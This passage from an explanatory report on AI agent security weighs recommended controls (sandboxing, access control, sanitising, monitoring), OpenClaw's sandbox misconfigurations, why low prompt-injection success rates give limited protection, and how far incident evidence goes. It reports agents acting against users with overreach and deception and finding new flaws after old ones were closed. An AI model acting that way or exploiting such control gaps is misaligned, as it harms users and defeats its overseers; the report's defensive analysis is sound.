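Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for every agent: sandboxing, fine-grained access control, sanitised inputs and outputs, and logging and monitoring. The first two would have prevented most of the damage, since an agent confined to one customer's code can't reveal another's. Sanitising inputs looks weaker because it includes searching for patterns of prompt injection, and the first product's defences failed partly because they relied on matching patterns. They also recommend checking the agent's requests against a fixed format, which is more dependable. They don't list stopping an agent or revoking its access as a separate control.

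Eykholt and colleagues also studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as of February 2026. OpenClaw had many of the recommended protections, including sandboxes and lists of permitted users and tools. But its rules applied at several levels, with a complicated order of precedence, and its main session ran outside the sandbox by default. Users could easily write a policy that didn't do what they intended, and an automated audit might not notice. A company that adds controls one by one from a list of 35 could have similar problems. Eykholt and colleagues would rather give developers ready-made, hardened sandboxes than expect each developer to become a security expert.

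Even a low published success rate for prompt injection, such as the little under 3% for hidden attacks on GPT-6 Sol, gives limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. The first IBM product made repeated attempts easy because it replied in detail even when an attack failed, and attackers could practise on a project of their own.

A success rate also measures only how often a model follows a planted instruction, not what the instruction can then achieve. The second IBM product had a debugging feature that let users run their own code without involving the model, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have protected the product.

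### How far the evidence goes

Most of what is known about the incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them, which have reasons to present themselves well. Their first explanations can also be wrong, as Anthropic's was. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

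These figures don't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use. AISI's 10 out of 122 runs came from a hard exercise with open internet access and the usual filters off. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. It is useful for seeing what can go wrong, but it doesn't count the runs without problems.

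Whether a baseline would have prevented these incidents is therefore a matter of judgement. All the evaluation incidents happened before *Agent Baseline* appeared on 30 July, so they can't show how well it works when companies follow it. None of these accounts compares organisations that meet a baseline with similar ones that don't. It's fairly safe to say that a baseline would have prevented what happened at Anthropic, where closing one connection would have been enough. This is much less certain for OpenAI, where agents found new flaws after the company had closed the old ones. AISI may eventually offer a partial comparison, because its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls and it is auditing past ones for similar behaviour.

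The survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite show how organisations identify their agents, but not whether organisations that give agents their own identities have fewer incidents.

Other industries have better incident data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation and healthcare use formal systems to collect reports of accidents and near misses, which investigators study individually and for patterns. Similar reports on agents would make a comparison possible, but a simple count of incidents would be misleading. The two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they would not have reported anything. A company that meets the visibility requirements will find more of its own incidents, and could therefore appear less safe than a competitor that doesn't check for them.
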